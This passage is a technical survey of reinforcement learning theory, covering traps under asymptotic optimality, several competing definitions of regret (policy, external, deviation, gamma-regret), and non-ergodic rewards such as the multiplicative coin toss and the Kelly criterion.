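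Asymptotic optimality does not penalize an agent for falling into a trap. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent also cannot avoid traps forever. If an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, and the true environment contains no "heaven", then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

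An event is accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability above some ε > 0. For a robot that regularly passes a cliff, falling off is accessible because a few steps to the side would take it over the edge. The No Heaven assumption is that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. The agent can still receive occasional rewards of 1, but not an unending supply of them.

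The proof's main lemma is that the agent tries every computable plan infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that the robot steps off the edge only n times. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the robot steps off an (n+1)th time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The robot's history is equally compatible with both environments. In the second one, the robot could get a value of 1 by stepping off at any later visit to the cliff, but it never does, and the value it gets instead stays below 1 by some margin. Its shortfall there doesn't go to zero, which contradicts the assumption that it is strongly optimal in all computable environments.

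If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving infinitely many attempts is zero. The robot is therefore either destroyed or eventually runs out of opportunities. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent that can no longer destroy itself must have lost much of its freedom to act, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm.

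A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, provided the dangerous situation comes up in a fixed fraction of all steps. In his thesis, Leike credits Toby Ord with stating the same dilemma: either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal.

Nobody can build an agent that fully meets the theorem's condition, because no computable policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. The proof also relies on environments in which the hundredth or millionth jump off a cliff leads to paradise, so the conclusion no longer follows if a designer excludes these environments from the class. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent could meet its condition and still stay away from the cliff for longer than any machine will last.

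An event can also become inaccessible without the agent being incapacitated. If somebody puts a fence along the cliff, falling off becomes inaccessible, but the robot has lost nothing of value. Cohen and colleagues concede that destruction, under a particular definition, might become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with real incapacity.

They present the result as applying to any agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". That is too broad, because the danger comes from the guarantee of asymptotic optimality, not from considering every computable environment possible. AIXI gives every computable environment some probability, but it is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that has a safe action worth 0.5 per step and another that may start to give 1 at some unknown time, or never.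 After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the second action will never give 1. With γ = 0.9, one more try would lower its expected value from 0.5 to at most 0.46, so it never tries again, even if the action starts to give 1 at step 200. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behavior where exploring is dangerous.

The theorem is therefore best read as an argument against making asymptotic optimality the goal in environments with traps. It seemed a modest replacement for sublinear regret because it requires only that the agent make the best of wherever it ends up. But an agent that destroys itself on the first step meets this standard immediately, while one that avoids every serious danger forever can't meet it unless the dangers go away by themselves. In a post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one of its authors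 concludes that an agent should leave all exploration to a person or some other trusted party. The paper's proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor.

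## Choosing what to compare the learner with

Regret as defined so far counts past damage, which asymptotic optimality ignores. But researchers also use "regret" for several other measures, including some that ignore past damage. In a bandit, all these definitions of regret give nearly the same result, because no pull changes what the learner can earn later. When actions have later effects, a learner can have no regret by one definition and linear regret by another.

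### Counting along the agent's own states

In the regret used so far, W(c, s, T) − W(L, s, T), the learner and the comparator start in the same state and then go their separate ways. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, propose a measure that follows only the learner. At every step, they compare its reward with the best discounted value available from the state it is in:

γ-regret(T) = Σ [(1 − γ)V\*(sₜ) − rₜ]

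The sum runs over the T steps, and the factor 1 − γ turns a discounted total into an average per step. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) uses a similar measure, the sum over all steps of V\*(sₜ) minus the discounted reward that the learner can expect from step t on. Multiplied by 1 − γ, this sum has an expected value within 1/(1 − γ) of the expected γ-regret, for any T.

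With γ = 0.99, V\* is 99 in front of the two doors, 100 behind the good one and 0 behind the bad one. The first step gives no reward and adds 0.99 to the γ-regret. Every later step adds 0, because behind either door the learner receives the best reward available there. After a million steps, the γ-regret is therefore 0.99 whichever door the learner took, while its regret from the common start is 0 if it took the good door and 999,999 if it took the bad one. In He and colleagues' version, taking the bad door adds 99 to the regret once, and later steps add nothing.

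He et al. acknowledge that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and get stuck there, so low regret does not ensure that it has learned a good policy. They call this the fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs. The limitation is real because no agent can tell the doors apart, but a measure that gives both doors the same score hides it.

In exchange, the regret bounds don't require that the learner be able to return to states it has left. The algorithm of He and colleagues keeps the γ-regret to order √(SAT/(1 − γ)) in any finite MDP once T is large enough, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a lower bound of the same order. Neither bound contains a diameter or a bias span. The discounted values of any two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), and this limit plays the same role as the diameter D in the analysis of UCRL2.

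As γ approaches 1, the γ-regret becomes the sum of g\*(sₜ) − rₜ, where g\*(sₜ) is the optimal gain from the learner's current state. In a weakly communicating MDP the optimal gain is the same in every state, so evaluating it at the comparator's states instead would give the same sum. The two sums can differ only when the MDP is multichain.

Liu and Su were concerned instead with agents that have little time. In their example, the learner starts in a poor region, separated from a rich one by a long row of states with negative reward. Suppose the reward per step is 1 in the poor region, 3 in the rich one, and −1 in each of the 1,000 states in between. Moving is then better than staying only in runs of more than 2,000 steps. A learner with 1,000 steps should stay put, but if it does, its regret against T times the optimal gain is 2,000. Its γ-regret is zero for γ = 0.99. This is a good argument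 against using the gain in short runs, but not against starting the comparator in the same state as the learner. A comparator that has to collect its reward in the same 1,000 steps would also stay put, and comparing the learner with it would still reveal the loss from a trap.

### Opponents that react

The same ambiguity arises in repeated games, where the learner's actions change how an opponent behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

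Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the learner's reward in round t, which may depend on all its actions so far. External regret, the standard measure in work on online learning, compares the learner with the best single action a:

External(T) = max over a of Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

In the first sum, the past remains the learner's own and only the current action changes. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of moves while the player secretly makes another. They propose policy regret, where the comparator has to live with the reactions to its own actions:

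Policy(T) = max over a of Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

(If the learner randomizes, both definitions use expected rewards.) The two are identical when the opponent ignores the learner's past moves. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, they give opposite verdicts:

| Learner | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

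The defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. Its opponent's recorded moves are one cooperation and 99 defections. Always cooperating against that record would earn only 3, so defecting looks like the best action. But a learner that had actually cooperated throughout would have earned 300. The opponent's record against the cooperator is 100 cooperations, and always defecting against that record would seem to earn 500.

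A learner can therefore lower its external regret in two ways, by earning more or by making the alternatives earn less. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action to which the opponent always responds with the maximum loss, and then keeps playing it. All the alternatives then do equally badly, so regret stops growing even though the learner keeps incurring the maximum loss.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that low external regret and low policy regret can be incompatible, so policy regret is not simply the stricter measure. Tit-for-tat is enough to prove this. Each time the learner cooperates, it gets at least 1 less than it would have by defecting against the same move, so its external regret can be sublinear only if the share of rounds in which it cooperates falls towards zero. Its average reward then falls towards 1, while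 constant cooperation earns 3 per round.

The 2018 paper gives its own example, in which a player earns 0.5 for playing the same action a third time in a row, 1 for switching after two equal actions, and 0 whenever the previous two actions differed. A player who never switches has no policy regret but an external regret of about T/2. But a player who cycles through A, A, B, B also averages 0.5 and has low regret of both kinds, so these payoffs don't force a conflict between the two.

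If an agent played against tit-for-tat, its MDP would have two states, one for each of its possible previous moves, and UCRL2 would learn to cooperate. Regret from a common start is thus a kind of policy regret that compares the learner with policies instead of constant actions. The number of states grows quickly when the opponent remembers more. With two actions and a memory of 20 rounds, there are about a million states.

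Players can have low policy regret and still do badly in a game. The 2018 paper shows that if both players use stable algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few moves it has seen hardly changes what it does next, and the common methods for minimizing external regret are stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such players end up defecting and each get 1 per round. Neither would gain by always cooperating, since the other would learn to defect anyway.

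Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, 2026) object that the stability condition rules out opponents that respond to recent moves, and that a constant action is a weak comparator. Their "repeated policy regret" keeps the opponents' strategies fixed but lets their moves change in response to the comparator, which can itself be a strategy that reacts and changes over time. When two players both use tit-for-tat, each gets 3 per round, and their repeated policy regret is sublinear even though their external regret grows by 2 per round.

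### What a limited memory restores

No learner can have sublinear policy regret against every environment that reacts to its actions. The 2012 proof by Arora and colleagues starts with an action that the learner picks in the first round with some probability p above zero. If the learner picks that action in the first round, it loses one point in every later round. Otherwise it loses nothing. Its expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while repeating any other action from the start would lose nothing. This is the same problem as the two-door example. From the second round on, all actions have the same result, so the learner's external regret is zero.

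An environment without traps can also make a particular algorithm perform badly. Exp3 is a standard bandit algorithm that works even if the arms have no fixed average losses. An opponent can run a copy of Exp3 on the player's past pulls and losses, and set each arm's loss to the probability that the copy would pull it. Against this opponent, Exp3 drifts towards pulling all arms equally often, and with two arms it keeps losing about half a point per round. A player who always pulled the same arm would lose less and less, because the losses would lower the copy's probability of pulling that arm.

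The 2012 paper recovers a guarantee by assuming that the opponent remembers only the learner's last m actions. The learner then groups the rounds into batches:

1. Ask an ordinary bandit algorithm for an action.
2. Repeat this action for τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
3. Report the average loss to the algorithm as if it were the result of one round.

Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect what the learner did before. Against tit-for-tat, a batch of 47 cooperations averages about 3 per round and a batch of 47 defections about 1, so the algorithm sees that cooperation pays. If the bandit algorithm has a regret of R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

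τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Short batches make the second term large, and long batches give the algorithm few chances to learn. For Exp3, the best batch length gives a bound of order (m + 1)T^(2/3). With two actions, m = 1 and losses between 0 and 1, the best batch length for a million rounds is 47, and the bound is about 43,000, or 4% of the largest possible loss. With a memory of 100 rounds, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until T reaches about ten million.

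The 2012 paper left open whether T^(2/3) could be improved to √T. Dekel and colleagues later showed that it can't be in the bandit setting, a result cited in Nguyen-Tang and Arora's *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*.

Limited memory works because any mistake stops affecting the opponent after m rounds, so the learner can recover from it. The 2012 paper notes that this assumption serves the same purpose as the fast recovery that Ryabko and Hutter require.

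An opponent that looks back only one round can still punish a single defection forever if it also looks at its own moves. Suppose it cooperates at first and then defects whenever either player defected in the previous round. After one defection by the learner, it defects, and its own defections then keep it defecting forever. A learner that doesn't know whether it faces this opponent or one that always cooperates has no good way to find out. If it never defects, it gets 3 per round from the unconditional cooperator instead of 5. If it defects once, the first opponent will never again give it more than 1 per round. No matter when the learner first defects, its policy regrets against the two opponents add up to at least 2T − 4, so one of them is at least T − 2. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that an early deviation can affect play long after m rounds even if every strategy has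 a finite memory. They prove that repeated policy regret is linear in the worst case unless the players respond similarly to similar histories, and they also have to limit how much the comparator changes over time.

Resets don't solve the problem either, if the opponent remembers earlier episodes. Nguyen-Tang and Arora study games played in episodes, each from the same starting state, against an opponent that may adapt to the learner's earlier policies. Their example is a government that sets taxes while its citizens respond, perhaps by moving away. If the opponent has unlimited memory, policy regret is again linear. Even if the opponent considers only the current policy and never changes how it responds, the regret is at least of order T or the number of policies, whichever is smaller. This is because the opponent may respond to two nearly identical policies in unrelated ways, so the learner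 has to try every policy. With 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 5 steps, there are about 10³⁰ deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora get regret of order √T by assuming that the opponent is "consistent", meaning that when two policies agree in some state at some step, its responses to them there agree as well.

### Deviation regret

Policy regret depends on how the environment would have responded to a different past, and in a single run nobody can observe that. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure for agents that never stop learning and never return to an earlier situation. It starts from a deviation φ, a systematic change to whatever policy the agent's learning rule σ selects. The deviation might alter the action in one state, or replace every policy with the same fixed one. At each step,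 the measure takes the history that the agent really has and compares the next H steps with and without the deviation:

ρ(T) = (1/T) Σ ( E[Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ₋₁] − E[Gₜ | σ, hₜ₋₁] )

Here Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1) rₜ₊H₋₁ is the discounted reward over those H steps. An agent does well if ρ(T) goes to zero or below for every deviation in a chosen set.

With H = 1 and constant actions as deviations, this is external regret divided by T. A longer horizon gives the environment time to react. For example, suppose an agent always defects against tit-for-tat, the deviation is to cooperate, and γ = 1. From any round after the first, cooperating immediately earns 0 instead of 1, so for H = 1 the agent seems right to defect. For H = 10, cooperating earns 0 and then 3 in each of the next nine rounds, for a total of 27, while defecting earns 10. Deviation regret therefore reflects the lost cooperation if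 the horizon is long enough for the agent to restore it. Against the unforgiving opponent, cooperating after the first defection earns nothing for any H, so the deviation regret of an agent that always defects goes to zero.

Elelimy and colleagues argue that this measure needs no ergodicity because using it never requires returning to a state or restarting the environment. Each history defines a new environment, consisting of everything that can happen from then on, and they judge the agent by how well it adapts to the environments it reaches. They say that estimating expected total reward requires resets. Average reward in one continuing run may depend mostly on which class of states the agent happened to end up in.

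One could object that the reward under a deviation is just as hypothetical. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025), the shorter of two papers with that title, answers this objection with importance sampling. If the agent chooses randomly, it will sometimes happen to do what the deviation would have done, and the estimate gives those stretches of the run more weight. Elelimy and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true deviation regret if the agent takes every action with at least some fixed probability at every step.

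That condition is demanding. If the minimum probability is 5% and H is 10, a single stretch can receive a weight of up to 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, so the estimate may need an enormous amount of data. The agent also has to keep taking every action forever, including any that leads into a trap. The theorem covers only how to measure deviation regret, not how to reduce it.

One experiment used PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, to train ten agents on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, with the resets removed. All ten improved at first, but all had failed by 20 million steps. Earlier snapshots of each agent's network then served as the deviations. When an agent was failing, its best snapshot would almost always have earned more from the same situations. A fall in average reward would have revealed the failure too, but the deviation regret also shows that the agent could have represented a better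 policy and had lost it.

Another objection is that a deviation would have led the agent to different situations. Elelimy and colleagues accept this and defend their choice with an example. An agent can stay in state 2 for a reward of 2 per step or in state 1 for 1 per step, and switching between them always gives a reward of −10. It starts in state 2, and γ is 0.5. If it has explored its way into state 1, staying there has a discounted value of 2, and switching back has a value of −8. They see no sense in comparing this agent with one that never left state 2. They add that with a large enough γ, the best policy would be to switch back, and the two kinds of regret would coincide. For these numbers, γ has to exceed 11/12. The example is communicating, so the loss is permanent only because the horizon is short. An agent that stays in state 1 for a million steps gets almost a million less total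 reward than if it had accepted the −10 once and switched back at the start.

They concede that deviation regret does not rank agents, because different agents reach different situations, and having less regret in one set of situations does not make an agent better than one with more regret in another. They expect a partial ordering at most. However, they reply that expected reward can also rank agents badly. In their example, the first action leads either to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. An agent that picks the easy game by default will outscore an excellent learner that happens to pick Go.

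This reply works because the agent has no information when it chooses. If the doors have a sign, as in the earlier example, an agent that ignores it and walks through the bad door makes an avoidable mistake. But the mistake affects only the first term of ρ(T), and its contribution vanishes as T grows, so deviation regret can't distinguish this agent from one that reads the sign. Deviation regret can show whether an agent still adapts, but not whether its earlier choices were careful.

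The paper also considers whether the measure would encourage agents to settle where there is nothing left to learn. It suggests letting H grow slowly over time, so that an agent in such a place eventually incurs regret for not leaving. If no deviation leads out, the agent is considered to be doing the best it can, as it is under asymptotic optimality.

### Comparators that know more than the learner

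The comparator in front of the doors has another advantage over the learner, because it is chosen using knowledge of which door is good. In a bandit, the comparator is likewise chosen using knowledge of the best arm, but the learner can find that arm by trying the arms repeatedly. If the comparator depends on information that the learner can never obtain, learning cannot remove the resulting regret.

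Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, calculate this part separately. Let x be the hidden state, h the history of observations and c(x, a) the cost of action a. The irreducible regret after h is

D(h) = min over a of E[c(x, a) | h] − E[min over a of c(x, a) | h]

In the first term, the decision-maker picks one action for all the states that h leaves possible. In the second, it sees x and picks the best action for each state. The total regret against a comparator that sees everything is the average of D(h) plus the loss from not yet making the best use of the observations, and only this loss can shrink with experience.

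Suppose a doctor can't tell which of two diseases a patient has, and 70% of such patients have the first. The right drug does no harm, while the wrong one does 10 units of harm to a patient with the first disease and 20 to a patient with the second. Giving everyone the drug for the first disease causes an average harm of 0.3 × 20 = 6, and giving everyone the other drug causes 0.7 × 10 = 7. The irreducible regret is therefore 6 per patient, or 6,000 over a thousand patients, even for a doctor who knows all these numbers.

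Hidden information doesn't always have this effect. D(h) is zero exactly when some single action is best in practically every state that h leaves possible. For example, if one drug cured both diseases, the doctor would have no regret even without knowing which disease the patient had.

By this calculation, the smallest possible Bayesian regret in the door example is entirely irreducible. A learner that picks the more likely door has no regret against a comparator that knows only what the learner knows. However, the formula treats the observations as fixed. If the learner could read a sign, or the doctor could order a test, a fair comparator must also choose whether to gather that information, and its return must include any loss from gathering it.

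Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, limit the comparator instead. They allow the environment to depend on the whole history, but measure regret against a chosen reference policy π:

Regret(π, T) = Σ [g(π) − rₜ]

For a set of policies, the regret is the largest such regret over the set. In one example, an agent runs a service station where each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free and finishes each step with probability 1/2. The rate at which customers arrive depends on the longest of the last dozen service times. The agent tracks only whether a customer is present, which is enough because the best policy is to serve everyone fast, earning $0.50 per step. Two simple agents, one of which occasionally tries fast service, never give up slow service, because one slow service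 in the last dozen is enough to hurt the station's reputation. An agent using an optimistic form of Q-learning eventually learns that fast service brings in more customers.

Dong and colleagues prove regret bounds for this algorithm that don't depend on the number of environment states. If the agent's summary of the past leaves out information that matters for predicting values, a loss per step remains that is at most proportional to the resulting prediction error.

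Dong and colleagues present the algorithm as competent in any environment, but their bounds also depend on the reward averaging time of the reference policy. This is the smallest number τ such that, from every possible history and for every T, the policy's expected average reward over the next T steps is within τ/T of its gain. For a policy that goes through the good door and earns 1 per step to have a finite averaging time, its average reward would have to approach 1 from behind the bad door too. Since it can't, its averaging time is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Their guarantee doesn't need a Markov state, but it does require that the reference policy can recover from anything the learner has done.

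### Six versions of regret

Here "vanish" means that the average regret per step goes to zero, or below it.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | When it can vanish | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a common start | The start and the environment | If the learner can recover, or can identify traps in advance | Whether the learner could have known better |
| Along the agent's own states | The states the learner visits | In any finite MDP with γ below 1 | Harm from reaching worse states |
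| External regret | The learner's past actions and the responses to them | Against any opponent, with algorithms such as Exp3 | Better responses that other actions would have brought about |
| Policy regret | The rule by which the environment responds | If the environment soon forgets the learner's past actions | Gains that would require several players to change at once |
| Deviation regret | The history up to each step | For H = 1, like external regret; no guarantee from the estimator for longer H | Carelessness on the way to the present situation |
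| Against a comparator that sees the full state | The environment, but not the information | If the observations eventually suffice to choose the best action | Whether the learner could have obtained the missing information |

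## When expected reward misdescribes a single run

Almost every version of regret described so far uses expected reward, which is an average over all possible runs. A deployed agent usually gets only one run. Often this makes little difference, because one long run resembles the average over many. But Baumann and colleagues argue that for some streams of reward, a single run differs so much from the average that an agent should not maximize expected reward, which would mean it should not minimize expected regret either.

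### Ergodic reward processes

For a given policy, there are two ways to average rewards. One is to pick a time step t and average the reward at that step over infinitely many runs, which gives the expected reward E[rₜ]. The other is to follow a single run and average its rewards over time. Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if the two agree with probability 1 for every t:

E[rₜ] = limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T as T goes to infinity

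The process is asymptotically ergodic if E[rₜ] only approaches this limit as t grows.

The robot that waits at A and moves on from B and C illustrates the difference. If it starts at A, its first reward is certain to be 1, but its long-run average is 0.625, so its rewards are asymptotically ergodic but not ergodic. They would be ergodic only if its starting place were random, with the stationary probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Few agents start this way, so asymptotic ergodicity is the more useful property.

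Baumann and colleagues prove that a policy's rewards are asymptotically ergodic if its Markov chain is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class. The proof assumes finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the transitions. Rewards can also be ergodic when the chain is not. Suppose a coin toss permanently sends an agent through one of two doors, and the agent earns 1 per step everywhere. The chain has two recurrent classes, but the rewards are ergodic because they never vary. If the agent earned 1 per step behind one door and 0 behind the other, the average over runs would be 0.5, but each run would average either 0 or 1 in the long run.

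Conversely, an ergodic chain does not guarantee ergodic rewards if the rewards depend on more than the latest transition, as in a game where each reward depends on how much the agent already has. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) gives a different example, an agent that switches at random between a state with reward 1 and a state with reward −1. This example doesn't work because the average reward goes to zero, which is also the expected reward. The total reward does wander further and further from zero, but after a million steps it is typically off by about 1,000, which is 0.001 per step.

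### A coin toss with a rising mean and a falling median

Peters (2019) uses such a game in *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics*. In the version that Baumann and colleagues study, an agent starts with 100 and stakes a share F of its wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails removes 40%. The reward is the change in wealth. The coin is an ergodic chain with two states, but the rewards also depend on all earlier tosses. Adding wealth to the state would restore the Markov property, but the chain would then have infinitely many states and no stationary distribution.

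The expected wealth after T rounds is

100 × (1 + 0.05F)^T

which is highest for F = 1, whatever T is. In a typical run, however, about half of the tosses are tails. If the agent stakes everything, one head and one tail together multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it loses 10% every two rounds. The table shows the results after 100 rounds.

| Share staked | Mean wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
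| Everything | 13,150 | 0.5 |
| Half | 1,181 | 100 |
| A quarter | 346 | 186 |

After 100 tosses, an agent that stakes everything has less than its original 100 in about 86% of runs. More than half of its mean final wealth comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which happen about once in 62,000 runs and leave it with over 100 million. If two agents bet on the same 100 tosses, the one that stakes a quarter finishes ahead of the one that stakes everything about 96% of the time. With 1,000 tosses, the agent that stakes a quarter finishes behind less than once in ten million runs.

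Staking everything is still the policy with the highest expected reward. Relative to that policy, the agent that stakes a quarter has an expected regret of about 12,800 after 100 rounds, and this regret grows exponentially with T.

Changing how the agent adds up its rewards over time does not help. With a discount factor of 0.95, staking everything has an expected discounted reward of 2,000, compared with about 33 for staking a quarter. Baumann and colleagues point out that methods for average reward also fail, because they too take the expected value before letting time go to infinity. (The expected reward per step then goes to infinity for every positive stake, and fastest for F = 1.)

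What does help is to look at the logarithm of wealth. Each toss adds either ln(1 + 0.5F) or ln(1 − 0.4F) to it, however much the agent already has. These changes are ergodic, so their average over one long run equals their expected value:

growth rate = ½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F)

The growth rate is highest at F = 0.25, where typical wealth grows by about 0.6% per round. It is zero at F = 0.5 and negative for larger stakes. Gamblers call the rule of choosing the stake with the highest growth rate the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. An ergodicity transformation is a function, such as the logarithm, that turns the total reward into a quantity whose changes are ergodic.

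### Training agents on the coin toss

Baumann and colleagues (2023) trained PPO on this game with three different rewards, for 100,000 episodes each, and tested each resulting policy in 100 runs of 1,000 tosses.

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

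Always staking a quarter would give a median of about 50,000, so none of the agents was optimal. The agent with the ordinary reward also had the lowest mean, although it was supposed to maximize the mean. Its mean over a million further test runs was about 48,000, but even this is a poor guide to the expected value. If the agent staked a constant share, a median of 0.00025 would imply a share of about 0.69 and a true mean of more than 10¹⁵. The runs that produce this mean are so rare that a learner can't practically estimate it from samples.

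The learned transformation doesn't require knowing that wealth multiplies. The algorithm records one run with F = 1 and fits a curve v(R) to the squared changes at each level of wealth R. It then uses

h(R) = ∫ dR / √v(R)

which stretches the scale where changes are small and compresses it where they are large. In the coin toss, a change is either 0.5R or −0.4R, so v(R) is proportional to R² and h is a logarithm.

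Baumann and colleagues also tried the method on two standard simulations, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a jointed arm. They changed the length of the pole or arm between training and testing. Over five runs, the transformation helped slightly with the pole. With the arm, only the agent trained on transformed rewards still worked at test time. Ergodicity doesn't easily explain the result for the pole. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step while the pole is up, so v is constant, h is a straight line and the transformation should change nothing.

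Another method estimates the growth rate directly. In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) maximize a weighted sum of expected reward and an estimated growth rate. The estimate is the Nth root of the sum of N consecutive rewards, with the sign of the sum preserved. They compared different weights over 100 episodes. Every positive weight on the growth rate did better than a weight of zero in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and most did in the pole task. Baumann and colleagues report that the method also finds a winning strategy for the coin toss.

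A true growth rate would compare wealth at two different times, whereas this estimate mainly reduces the influence of large rewards. With N = 2, as in Lunar Lander, a total of 100 counts as 10 and a total of 400 as 20. Sheng and Baumann also assume that the underlying Markov chain is irreducible and aperiodic. Under that assumption, if the rewards depend only on the transitions, they are already asymptotically ergodic by the theorem above. The better scores in these simulations may therefore come from reducing the influence of extreme rewards rather than from closing a gap between the two averages.

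Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, let the agent face the same bet several times in each episode instead of transforming the reward. In their first experiment, the agent can multiply its wealth by 1.2 for certain, or take a gamble that halves its wealth with probability p and doubles it otherwise. The gamble has the higher mean if p is below 0.53, but the higher growth rate only if p is below 0.37. Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents for 10,000 episodes at each value of p. Agents that made one decision per episode switched to the safe option at about 0.53. With repeated decisions, the switch moved towards 0.37.

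In the second experiment, agents chose what share of their wealth to stake on a bet that either triples the stake or reduces it to a fifth. When the two outcomes are equally likely, staking everything maximizes expected wealth, while the Kelly criterion gives a stake of 37.5%. Verbruggen and colleagues trained 20 agents for 100,000 episodes at each setting, with between 1 and 20 rounds per episode. Agents trained with more rounds per episode chose stakes closer to the Kelly stakes.

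But the reward in this experiment is still final wealth minus initial wealth, and staking everything maximizes its expected value for any number of rounds. The agents learn to be cautious because they rarely see the runs that make up most of that expected value. With 20 rounds at even odds, 64% of the expected final wealth from staking everything comes from runs with at least 19 wins, which happen about once in 50,000 episodes. Verbruggen and colleagues give a similar explanation, that typical outcomes dominate what the agent experiences. The method therefore works only while the agent has too little data to learn its stated objective, because an agent that estimated expected wealth accurately would go back to staking everything.

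### When a longer horizon is enough

Baumann and colleagues introduce the problem with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowded area, where each trip carries a 1% risk that somebody will permanently wreck the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The expected reward per trip is 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 on the direct route and 80 on the safe one, but a robot that always takes the direct route is almost certain to be destroyed eventually.

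This example does not show that expected reward is the wrong objective, because the comparison covers only a single trip. Over n trips, the expected totals are

direct: 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), safe: 80n

and the safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip on. If both robots have the same amount of time instead of the same number of trips, the safe route takes the lead after about 1,900 steps. The expected total for the direct route never exceeds 8,910 points, while the safe route earns 4 points per step indefinitely. An agent that maximizes expected reward over a long enough horizon therefore takes the safe route, and always taking the direct route has linear expected regret.

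The rewards on the direct route are also asymptotically ergodic by Baumann and colleagues' theorem, because the chain's only recurrent class is the destroyed robot and both averages go to zero. They nevertheless list such absorbing states as a way ergodicity can fail. It does fail under the strict definition, since the expected reward on the first trip is not zero. But of their two worked examples, only the coin toss has averages that still differ in the long run.

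In the coin toss, a few lucky runs can produce the mean because rewards have no upper limit. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a policy's expected average reward is 0.5, at least a third of runs must average 0.25 or more, because no run can average more than 1. A policy with two recurrent classes can still average 1 in some runs and 0 in the rest, but the mean is then the fraction of runs that average 1. The regret bounds for UCRL2 and its successors assume rewards between 0 and 1, so they don't apply to wealth in the coin toss.

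### Growth and logarithmic utility

None of this requires giving up expected values. In expected utility theory, a utility function assigns a subjective value to every amount of money, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the expected utility after T rounds of the coin toss is ln 100 plus T times the growth rate, so maximizing expected utility is the same as maximizing growth. The agents in the 2023 experiments also maximized an expected value, but of a different reward.

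Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, derives the same result for an investor who divides money between a risky asset and a safe one. Let μ be the expected return of the risky asset, σ its volatility and r the safe return. A portfolio with a share θ in the risky asset grows at the rate

r + (μ − r)θ − ½σ²θ²

which is highest at θ = (μ − r)/σ². For a standard family of utility functions, the last term is multiplied by the investor's relative risk aversion a, and the best share is (μ − r)/(aσ²). Logarithmic utility is the case a = 1. With μ = 7%, r = 2% and σ = 20%, an investor who maximizes growth borrows money to hold 125% of their wealth in the risky asset, while one with a = 2 holds 62.5%. In the coin toss, an agent with a = 2 would stake only about 12% per round.

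Growth maximization therefore implies one particular attitude to risk. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) argue that this attitude follows from how wealth changes, not from taste. They describe ergodicity economics, a research program that assumes people maximize the growth of their wealth over time. Under that assumption, the right transformation of wealth is logarithmic if gains and losses multiply wealth, and linear if they add or subtract fixed amounts. Baumann and colleagues (2023) saw this as an advantage for machines, which have no psychology from which to derive a utility function.

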